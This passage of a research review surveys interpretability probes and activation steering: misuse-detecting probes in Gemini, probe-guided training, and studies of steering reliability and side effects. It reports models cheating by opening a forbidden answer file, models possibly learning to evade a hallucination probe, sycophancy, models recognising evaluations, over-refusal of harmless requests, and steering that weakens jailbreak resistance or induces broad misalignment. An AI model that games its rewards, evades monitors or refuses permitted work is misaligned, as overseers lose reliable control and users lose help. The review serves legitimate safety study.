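Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for detecting misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Pairing the probes with a language model prompted to do the same job gave the best accuracy, and the computing required stayed low because probes need so little. But according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a standard type of probe trained on short texts missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in long ones, and Google's researchers had to design a new type for long texts.

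Outside these large companies, monitoring can be awkward because users can read only what the inference engine exposes. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) presents a library that extracts internal values while a model runs. When memory or bandwidth is short, the library can extract fewer or less precise values so that monitoring doesn't delay the model's replies.

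### Using internal signals in training

A company can also use what a probe detects to decide what a model should learn. Goodfire says on its website that it cut hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by 58 per cent "by using interpretability to guide model training". It also says that each intervention cost about 90 times less than using a language model as judge, and that scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall.

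The training was a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Part of the reward came from a probe that detects hallucinations, so the model might learn to produce hallucinations the probe misses, instead of hallucinating less. To reduce this risk, Goodfire had the probe read a frozen copy of the model, whose weights didn't change during training. The model being trained could then influence the probe only through the text it wrote, not by changing its own activations.

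Not all of the 58 per cent reduction can be credited to training, however. Rosa Del Mar (2026), apparently a summary of a podcast interview with Goodfire, lists a run-time intervention as a major cause. When the probe fired, the program inserted tokens into the reply that prompted the model to check what it had just written. This also kept one mistake from leading to others. A customer who adopted the trained model without this mechanism might see a much smaller reduction. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an earlier episode with two of Goodfire's founders, describes the method as a proof of concept, which seems fairer than the description on the website.

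In November 2026, Goodfire announced a broader version of the idea, which aims to reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer itself. Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models mathematical puzzles and a file containing the answers, but told them not to open the file. Because ordinary training rewarded correct answers, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise activations associated with cheating, and says this sharply reduced the cheating. The company also reports that the technique made models less sycophantic and medical-image models less reliant on misleading clues.

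So far, Goodfire has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, told TIME that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read. That may be right, but a larger model might also be better at finding ways to cheat that the probe doesn't detect.

Training on internal signals doesn't avoid side effects either. In *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discusses a method for predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training begins. Once the researchers had identified an unwanted behavior the model would learn, they could remove the examples responsible or change the rewards. The two remedies worked about equally well and caused similar amounts of unintended damage. Balsam says Goodfire has repeated the work at the scale of Kimi K3 and GLM,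 two families of large open-weight models.

### Has commercial use moved away from run-time steering?

In 2024, Goodfire's Ho was promoting "a rich, expressive programming language of neurons" for adjusting finished models. By 2026 the company had deprecated the API and was selling tools to people who train models. IBM's plug-in can read and change activations, but nearly all its published uses involve reading them. Rakuten, Google and Anthropic have each run probes on real traffic. This makes the case for monitoring fairly strong, although most of the figures come from these companies or their suppliers.

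It's harder to show that the whole industry has shifted, because there may have been little run-time steering to abandon. Goodfire named Rakuten among Ember's early partners, but the use it later documented was a filter. Neither Goodfire nor IBM names a company that adjusts features or vectors in a product its customers use. A provider could steer its own closed model without telling anyone. The plug-ins that make steering practical on a busy server are also recent, so its use could still grow. There is even less evidence for training, and it comes mainly from Goodfire's own experiments, the latest of which used small models.

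Companies may find monitoring easier to adopt than steering. They can test a probe on labelled examples like any other classifier, and a false alarm often leads only to a second check, whereas a badly chosen steering vector can spoil replies that were fine before. The shop could use a probe to flag doubtful refund requests and send those conversations to staff, which would make its refunds more cautious without changing the model.

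## How reliably does steering produce the intended effect?

If a probe wrongly flags a refund request, a staff member rechecks it and little harm is done. A steering vector changes the reply itself, so the shop owner needs to know how often it will do what she wants. The vector might make the model more cautious on average but less cautious with some customers. It might work on one model and fail on the next one the shop adopts. It might reduce refunds for a reason unrelated to caution, such as making the model contradict whatever customers say. A demonstration on a few chosen prompts doesn't rule out any of these problems.

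### Steering 512 concepts

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) provide some of the broadest evidence that steering works. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which *Science* published in February 2026, they steered open models towards 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place.

For each concept, the researchers ask the model for its opinion of several hundred general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with an instruction that activates the concept, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they save the activation for one token near the end of each prompt. They then fit a predictor $f$ that uses an activation $h$ to estimate whether the prompt contained the instruction.

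A difference of means would simply subtract the two averages. A Recursive Feature Machine, the algorithm in this study, looks for the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive. The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ lists how much the prediction would change if each number in $h$ rose slightly. The algorithm combines the gradients for all $n$ prompts:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_{i})\,\nabla f(h_{i})^{\top}$$

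The steering vector is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction in which a small change to the activation affects the prediction most on average. The algorithm is recursive because it uses $M$ to give the important directions more weight, refits the predictor, and then recomputes $M$.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a predictor that depended only on caution would have gradients of the form $(g, 0)$, and the vector would be $(1, 0)$. But if formality also helped distinguish the two sets of prompts, the vector would tilt towards formality, as it did with difference of means.

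The hook adds a layer-specific vector at nearly every layer. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi and improved a model's translation of Python code into C++.

The success rate is the share of concepts for which the steered replies express the intended concept. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that the original procedure succeeded for 49.3 per cent of the 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. That is a lot of concepts for so little computing, but an engineer who wanted to steer towards one particular concept would have had only about an even chance of success.

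Many of the failures came from the choice of which token to take activations from. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The original procedure used activations from the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues changed only this choice, keeping the model, prompts and algorithm the same. The table shows the percentage of concepts they steered successfully.

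| Concepts | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Loved places | 76.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 33.4 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 13.5 | 54.7 | 33.9 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Average | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 |

No single token was best for everything. The closing marker worked for almost every mood but only about a tenth of the fears, while the opening marker worked for three quarters of the fears. An engineer couldn't test every combination of the 32 layers and four tokens.

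They instead chose, at each layer, the token that attends most to the instruction, which raised the average to 78.2 per cent. They also stopped treating all prompts with an instruction as equally good examples. Telling a model to act afraid of snakes changes its answer about its greatest fear, but may hardly affect its answer about the colour of the sky. They therefore had the predictor estimate how much the token attended to the instruction, instead of whether there was one, and success reached about 95 per cent.

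So a concept that appears impossible to steer may only need a different vector. But the 95 per cent figure is a share of concepts, so the shop can't use it to work out what proportion of its customers would get a suitably cautious reply.

### Inputs that move the opposite way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personality traits and opinions, with two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they subtracted the score of the unwanted answer from that of the wanted one:

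$$m = z_{+} - z_{-}$$

They calculated $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. A positive slope means more steering favours the wanted answer, and a negative slope means it favours the other one.

A steering vector can seem to work on average while making some replies worse. If one customer's question has a slope of 2 and another's has a slope of −1, the average is still positive, at 0.5. Tan and colleagues found a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, in every dataset they evaluated. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

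The form of the answers caused part of the variation. A vector often worked better when the wanted answer had one particular letter, even though the wanted answer was "A" in half of the training examples and "B" in the other half, which should have cancelled out the effect of the letters. The favoured letter varied between datasets, and some datasets showed a similar bias towards "Yes" or "No". In many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

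Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts after computing the vectors, adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The behaviours that had been easiest to steer mostly remained so, with a rank correlation between the original and changed prompts of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean an identical order). But the effects were generally smaller, and some vectors that had worked well failed after a reasonable change of wording.

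*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that, in these results, vectors transfer best when the model already shows the behaviour without steering. This is awkward for an owner who wants a caution vector because her model isn't cautious enough.

The models in these experiments are old, and choosing between two letters is a narrow test. A negative slope can also be too small to change the answer. Even so, the experiments show that an engineer should look at the distribution of effects, not only the average.

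### One setting under changing conditions

A researcher can try a new steering strength for each test, but a business will usually set the strength once. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this constraint by choosing one strength for each method on separate calibration questions and keeping it for every later test. To pass, a method must produce the intended behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep working when the prompts change.

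They tested six models on eight behaviours with four methods, all of which add a fixed vector at one layer. For hallucination and refusal, the table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the intended answer. CAA is contrastive activation addition. PCA uses the main axis along which the activations vary. ITI is inference-time intervention, which its designers first used to make answers more truthful.

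| Behaviour and model | No steering | CAA | PCA | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 2 7B Chat | 58 | 84 | 28 | 88 |
| Hallucination, Llama 2 13B Chat | 58 | 58 | 50 | 70 |
| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 | 56 | 50 | 52 |
| Hallucination, Gemma 7B | 72 | 88 | 72 | 78 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 7B Chat | 66 | 78 | 62 | 82 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 13B Chat | 68 | 76 | 64 | 76 |
| Refusal, Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 82 | 76 | 76 |
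| Refusal, Gemma 7B | 32 | 54 | 42 | 74 |

The results depend heavily on the method. On hallucination in the smaller Llama model, ITI raised the figure by 30 percentage points, while PCA lowered it by 30. The results also depend on the model, even within the same family. CAA raised the same figure by 26 points in the smaller Llama model but did not raise it in the larger one.

For the third test, Ding and colleagues gave the model a role to play, reworded the prompt's template, translated the text, reduced the number of examples or encoded the prompt as a string of letters and digits. They conclude that existing methods are substantially brittle under such changes. For CAA on the hallucination questions, the losses were fairly modest. When the prompt assigned a role, the main control score fell from 0.78 to 0.67 in the smaller Llama model and from 0.80 to 0.75 in Gemma 7B, but rose from 0.52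 to 0.53 in Qwen. Both scores in each comparison come from steered models, so they don't show how much the role would have changed the unsteered model. The smaller Llama model's 0.67 was still above the 0.59 it scored without steering on ordinary prompts.

### Does a method carry over to other models?

Tan and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen largely agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. This is consistent with the table above, because two models can agree that one behaviour is easier to steer than another and still respond by very different amounts. The shop needs a large enough effect in its own model, which the ranking doesn't guarantee.

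Other kinds of steering vary just as much. Function vectors and task vectors come from activations recorded while a model works through examples of a task, and they make it perform the task without the examples. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises from earlier to later layers, which often makes answers more factual. The original studies of all three used only a few models. A wider test covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Many showed no improvement, and some got worse. A method's success on one well-known model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

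### Steering longer texts

The shop's model writes free-form replies to customers instead of choosing between "A" and "B". In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested steering on summaries that the models wrote freely. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. The source texts were messenger conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Each vector came from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. They usually tested each setting on 250 source texts, at strengths from −5 to 5.

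The vectors changed the summaries' topic, sentiment and readability across all datasets and model sizes. With the smallest Llama model and the news articles, the average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. At a strength of 1, the scores had a spread of 0.5 around the average, so many summaries probably remained neutral or negative.

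Toxicity was much harder to induce. The toxicity vector usually had no effect until the strength reached about 2, and by then the text had begun to deteriorate. Braun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to safety training, which taught the models to avoid toxic language. Strengths above 2 in either direction also damaged the summaries for the other properties, first with invented facts that suited the steering and then with repeated words. Steering therefore worked on realistic writing, but only within a fairly narrow range of strengths.

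This result is better than the multiple-choice studies might suggest. Sentiment and readability affect many words in a summary, so a shift in the average is easy to produce and detect. But a refund decision may depend on a single sentence, and a friendlier or simpler explanation won't help if the decision is wrong.

### Does the label explain the effect?

Suppose the caution vector lowers the share of refund requests the model approves from 60 to 40 per cent. The vector may represent caution, but it could also disrupt the model so badly that it rarely approves anything, or make it oppose the customer. A model that opposed everyone might insist on paying a customer who admitted that he didn't deserve a refund. Comparing approval rates before and after steering can't separate these explanations, because each could account for the drop. The owner also needs to know how the model would have behaved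 if the engineer had added a different direction.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, make this comparison for a vector against sycophancy. They first have to decide what counts as a fair amount of steering. Giving every direction the same length isn't enough, since a model may be very sensitive to one direction and almost indifferent to another. They instead measure how much steering changes the token probabilities on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with sycophancy:

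$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{steered}}\right)\right]$$

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the steered probabilities are from the original ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the neutral prompts. The strength of each direction is adjusted until $\kappa$ lies between 0.09 and 0.11, so all the directions disturb the model about equally.

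They compared the real vector with three groups of 320 control directions at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The first group pointed in completely random directions. The second was random too, but stayed within the eight main axes along which the model's activations varied. For the third, they rebuilt the vector from the original pairs of examples after tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two members. If $d_{i}$ is the difference between the activations in pair $i$, and $\epsilon_{i}$ is randomly 1 or −1, then the control direction is

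$$v_{\text{coin}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_{i} d_{i}$$

On 128 test questions, the real vector shifted the token scores towards the desired answer by an average of 4.23.

| Control directions | Shift exceeded by the top 5% | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the main axes | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Coin tosses | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

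One in 20 random directions had more than half the effect of the real vector. An engineer who saw a shift of 2.4 from such a direction could easily mistake that direction for the model's direction for honesty.

The real vector's average clearly beat the first two groups, but four coin-toss directions did better. That put the probability at 1.6 per cent, slightly above the 1 per cent limit that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. They then found that many of the coin-toss directions resembled the real vector, which made the comparison less independent than it looked.

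Suppose, for example, that the shop has 100 pairs of replies and that every pair differs by exactly (2, 1). If the coin tosses leave 55 pairs alone and swap 45, the average is (0.2, 0.1), which is the original vector at a tenth of its length. Matching the disturbance then multiplies the strength by ten, making the control identical to the vector it was supposed to test. More pairs wouldn't solve the problem. In the real data, about a quarter of the coin-toss directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that outperformed the real vector were above 0.8.

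Within this group, directions more similar to the real vector tended to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the direction mattered and not just the amount of disturbance. It doesn't establish that the direction represents resistance to sycophancy, because the paired examples could also differ consistently in some other way.

The vector also failed a stricter requirement, that its worst results be better than the controls' worst results. On seven of the 128 questions, it shifted the score by at least 1.5 in the wrong direction. So the opposite effects that Tan and colleagues found also occur in a newer model, even when the vector's average effect is large.

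A vector that made the models continue English text in French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, a small departure from the statistical assumptions was enough to undo all of these passes.

Changing the scores of prepared answers also proved easier than changing what a model writes. Three people rated freely written replies, and their ratings gave evidence that steering corrected facts as intended in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. Luo and colleagues could not rely on an automatic judge because its ratings agreed too poorly with the human ones. A shop testing its caution vector with an automatic judge should therefore have staff check some of the judge's ratings.

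### Will steering work on more capable models?

Beaglehole and colleagues tested hundreds of concepts and found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. However, newer models may differ from older ones in much more than size, and the result also depends on how they obtained the vectors. In a single model, the choice of token changed the success rate for fears from 10 to 75 per cent, so part of the difference between models could come from the same choice suiting some of them better.

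Braun and colleagues provide some independent support. In their experiments, larger models kept writing coherent and accurate summaries at steering strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones, so engineers should be able to steer larger models more strongly. Davarmanesh and colleagues also successfully steered models with up to 70 billion weights.

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* takes the opposite view. It tests whether steering can make a model believe something false, which matters because AI developers may want to steer models away from the belief that they are being tested. Gemma 3 models of different sizes were asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon, but the steering vector, made from the difference between "owl" and "hawk", pushed the models towards "owl". The steered models were also given five short Python problems to check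 whether they could still do other work.

Some strengths made the smaller models give the wrong answer without doing too much damage, but the larger models became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. The author repeated the test on only the three smaller models, with one question about a capital city and another about a planet, and again found that the useful range of strengths narrowed as model size increased.

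Three factual questions and five programming problems are very little evidence for a general trend. Readers of the post objected that it used the simplest kind of steering, and recommended steering more layers and using more varied questions. One reader reported seeing no clear limit when testing another method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion weights. The author accepts that a specific false fact may be unusually difficult to induce, and suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, so that a vector that disturbs one route to the answer would leave others working.

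There is also evidence that a large model can recover after steering pushes it off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the topic of body positions while it answered a mathematics question. They found signs that the model detects when its answer has gone off topic and corrects itself. They didn't test whether it resists steering towards harmful content in the same way.

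Davarmanesh and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B, and steered it towards moods, fears and personas. The two findings are compatible, because a model can reasonably respond to many prompts as a frightened person, but discussing body positions doesn't help it solve an equation. A larger model may be better both at expressing a concept that fits the task and at ignoring one that doesn't.

The forum post's prediction that steering will fail *soon* relies mostly on an analogy. Models went from showing the first signs of recognising tests in 2024 to complicating outside evaluations in 2025, and the author thinks resistance to steering could develop as quickly. It could, but the experiments so far don't measure such a trend. UC San Diego notes that Beaglehole's team couldn't test closed models such as Claude, so their findings on scale don't cover those models either. For the shop, caution about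 refunds is much more like a persona than a false fact, and a larger open model might well be easier to steer this way. The engineer would still have to recompute the vector and repeat her tests whenever the shop changed models.

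## What else changes when a model is steered?

Suppose the caution vector passes the engineer's tests and the shop's model now asks for receipts, as the owner wanted. The vector may have changed other things that those tests didn't measure. The model might become less fluent, with clumsy or repetitive replies. It might lose some ability and miscalculate a delivery date that it used to get right. A related behaviour might shift, so that the model replies suspiciously to customers who only want to know the opening hours. The replies might also drift in ways that only appear in long conversations, such as a fifteenth reply that repeats the three before it. Lowering the limit in the billing program would cause none of these problems.

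### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested the same model more systematically, five months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views, and steered with each at strengths from −20 to 20. To check whether steering reduced the model's abilities, they tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and on a set of medical questions. Accuracy on MMLU was highest at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that this range was the same for all 29 features.

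Within this range, many features had the effects their labels suggested. Moving the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while the feature for immigration itself increased them by only 3.9 per cent. Steering a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent. An engineer who wanted fairer answers might well have chosen that feature for its label and made the answers more biased.

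The researchers found two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, that tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in one test. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature to 5 reduced age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on that test. However, they examined only 29 of millions of features. They also estimated each answer from ten samples, which made small effects hard to detect. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

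### When steering costs accuracy

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Ember's Auto Steer function on two Llama models with 14 requested behaviours, such as being humorous, concise or empathetic. The models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, and had to write out their reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini gave the reasoning two scores out of 5, one for coherence and one for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

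| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

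Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18 percentage points and the larger one's by 12. The loss varied greatly with the behaviour requested. The smaller model still answered 60.8 per cent of the questions correctly when steered to be concise, but only 24.7 per cent when steered to be educational and accessible, which is about what guessing among four options would achieve.

Some of this apparent loss of ability was a loss of fluency. The researchers counted a reply as wrong if it didn't mark its answer in the required way, which happened mostly in incoherent replies. Across all replies, those rated least coherent were right 30 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 per cent for those rated most coherent.

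Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to steering rather than to the behaviours themselves, because accuracy didn't fall when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. But the prompt hardly changed the behaviour, especially in the larger model, which weakens this argument. A model that joked throughout an exam might lose marks whether steering or a prompt caused the joking. They also call the trade-off fundamental, but results from one automatic method, at the settings it selects, can't establish that. The earlier result from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that gentler settings can reduce accuracy much less.

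### Changes that an exam doesn't detect

A model can keep its exam marks and still become more flattering or change its political leanings. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for such changes with 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour, honesty and moral judgement. They used five methods to steer three models with 2 to 8 billion weights towards less bias, fewer hallucinations or fewer refusals. After each intervention they measured the untargeted behaviours as well, and summarised the changes as

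$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}(y_{d}' - y_{d})^{2}}$$

where $y_{d}$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ before steering, $y_{d}'$ is its score afterwards, and $n$ is the number of untargeted datasets. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but $E$ is 10 points. The measure treats improvements and losses alike, so a high value means that the change wasn't local, but not necessarily that the model got worse.

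All five methods substantially changed behaviours that they weren't aimed at. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76 per cent. Weakening refusals often harmed everyday moral judgement too, by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucinations shifted political answers by up to 25 per cent to the right or 28 per cent to the left, depending on the model. These figures are the extremes, but engineers can't assume that a vector that is harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

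By default, Siu and colleagues had already discarded any steering setting that changed the next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. This precaution is sensible, but it evidently doesn't limit the change to the targeted behavior.

### Answering harmless questions and refusing harmful ones

Some models refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Asked how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, such a model may decline. Steering can make it more willing to help, but it must still decline to explain how to make a bomb. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, use this case to divide locality, which they call specificity, into three requirements:

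- *General specificity* means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- *Control specificity* means that it preserves closely related behaviour, in this case the refusal of harmful requests.
- *Robust specificity* means that it preserves this related behaviour when conditions change, for example when someone adds a jailbreak to a harmful request.

The researchers tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Each method either used examples that included refusals of harmful requests or protected such refusals in another way. The researchers chose the steering strength that best combined answering harmless requests with refusing harmful ones. For the final test, they paired each of 25 jailbreak prompts with each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 cases.

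The table shows the results for difference of means, with the figures before and after steering in each cell. The first column of figures gives the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered. The other two give safety scores out of 100, based on how harmful a separate classifier judged the replies to be.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, harmful requests with jailbreaks |
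|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering halved Llama 8B's already poor safety score on the jailbreak test. An engineer who stopped after the second test would probably approve the vector, because the model answers more harmless questions and its safety score on plain harmful requests has hardly changed. All five methods made all four models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, although the models mostly kept their general abilities.

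Jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, and the activations for these disguised requests lie much closer to those for harmless ones. This may be why a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests also weakens its resistance to jailbreaks. One method removes from the vector whatever it shares with the direction for genuine refusals. With this method, every model lost less resistance to jailbreaks than with difference of means, but still lost 9 to 25 points.

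Goyal and Daumé note that engineers could include known jailbreaks when they tune the vector, but this may not help against new ones. The shop would have a similar problem if it steered its model to be less strict with honest customers. Its tests would need to include dishonest customers with plausible stories, because their requests look most like those of honest customers.

### Broad effects from narrow training

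Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow subject can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can cause the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on programming answers with security flaws, then computed a vector from the resulting changes in its activations. The original model almost never gave harmful answers without the vector, but with it added, the model gave them in all 16 categories of request they tested, most of which had nothing to do with programming.

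Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports had similarly broad effects. In the programming case, coherent harmful answers were more common overall with the vector than in the fine-tuned model, and they contained less stray code. Stronger steering produced more of these answers up to a point, after which the text began to lose coherence.

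The training examples were all deliberately bad, so these results don't imply that a vector from well-handled refund conversations would do harm. But the owner can't assume that a vector made from narrow examples will have a narrow effect.

### Drift over long conversations

Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely in single-turn chat, although people increasingly use the same models as agents that work with other software. The model writes each new reply from text that includes its earlier steered replies, so a slight tendency to repeat itself can grow.

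*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested this with two copies of Llama-3.3-70B. One had instructions to be dismissive, but the researchers steered it towards compassion. The other played a distressed person looking for support. The researchers compared steering every token by the same amount with two selective methods, which skip a token if its activation is already on the compassionate side of a threshold.

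All three methods kept the model compassionate over 40 conversations of ten turns. Its coherence declined under the constant push but held up under the selective methods. In another set of 20 five-turn conversations, the model had to admit to a mistake, and it stayed coherent under every method. The constant push produced the most repetition in both sets. Models repeat themselves more in longer conversations even without steering, but the constant push added to this.

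Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts in longer conversations and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept. With contrastive activation addition, the share fell from 36 per cent at the first turn to 10 per cent at the twentieth, as the model got stuck repeating itself. With their own method, described below, it fell from 93 to 80 per cent. When they instead put the request in the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, it fell from 91 to 71 per cent because the model gradually strayed from the concept. Drift therefore also happens with prompting, but five concepts in one model are too few to show which approach lasts longest in general.

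### Can an engineer forecast the side effects?

Testing every behaviour a vector might change takes a lot of computation. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured how common side effects are, then tried to predict them without steering the model. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, showing initiative and disclosing uncertainty. In each of three models with 4 to 12 billion weights, they found vectors that worked reliably for 47 to 52 of these. They steered with each vector at five strengths that didn't make the text degenerate, and had another model score every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 replies per model.

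A typical vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. Vectors that made replies more elaborate tended to increase both initiative and depth of explanation and to reduce conciseness, and this single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the effects.

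The similarity in direction between two steering vectors is a poor guide to how steering one behaviour will affect the other. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, while side effects often depend on which behaviour is steered. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of pairs with significant effects both ways. A vector's similarity to the direction for refusal also failed to predict its effect on refusals, so a low similarity is not evidence that the vector is safe.

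Ong and colleagues instead estimate what happens to a vector as it passes through the next few layers. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, they learn a table of numbers $W$ that predicts later activations from earlier ones. They also train a probe $r_{j}$ to detect each behaviour $j$ in the later activations. The forecast for the effect of vector $v_{i}$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_{i}) \cdot r_{j}$$

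In two dimensions, suppose the caution vector is (2, 1) and $W$ turns it into (1.8, 1.4) a few layers later. If the probe for friendliness is (0.2, −0.5), the forecast is 0.36 − 0.70 = −0.34, so the engineer should expect less friendly replies. She needs the probe to make this forecast, but she doesn't need a steering vector for friendliness.

For the strongest tenth of its predictions, the method was right 68 to 78 per cent of the time about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It did less well at ranking all the side effects of a vector. The average correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain similarity. Repeating the measurements on different prompts gave correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, so the side effects were much more consistent than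 the method's predictions captured.

These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect well. The method also doesn't estimate the size of an effect. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering. A list of these identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but compiling it requires experiments with other vectors. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. A second model largely agreed with the first, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

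An engineer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but she would still need to run the tests, because even its most confident predictions get the direction wrong between a fifth and a third of the time.

### Reducing the damage

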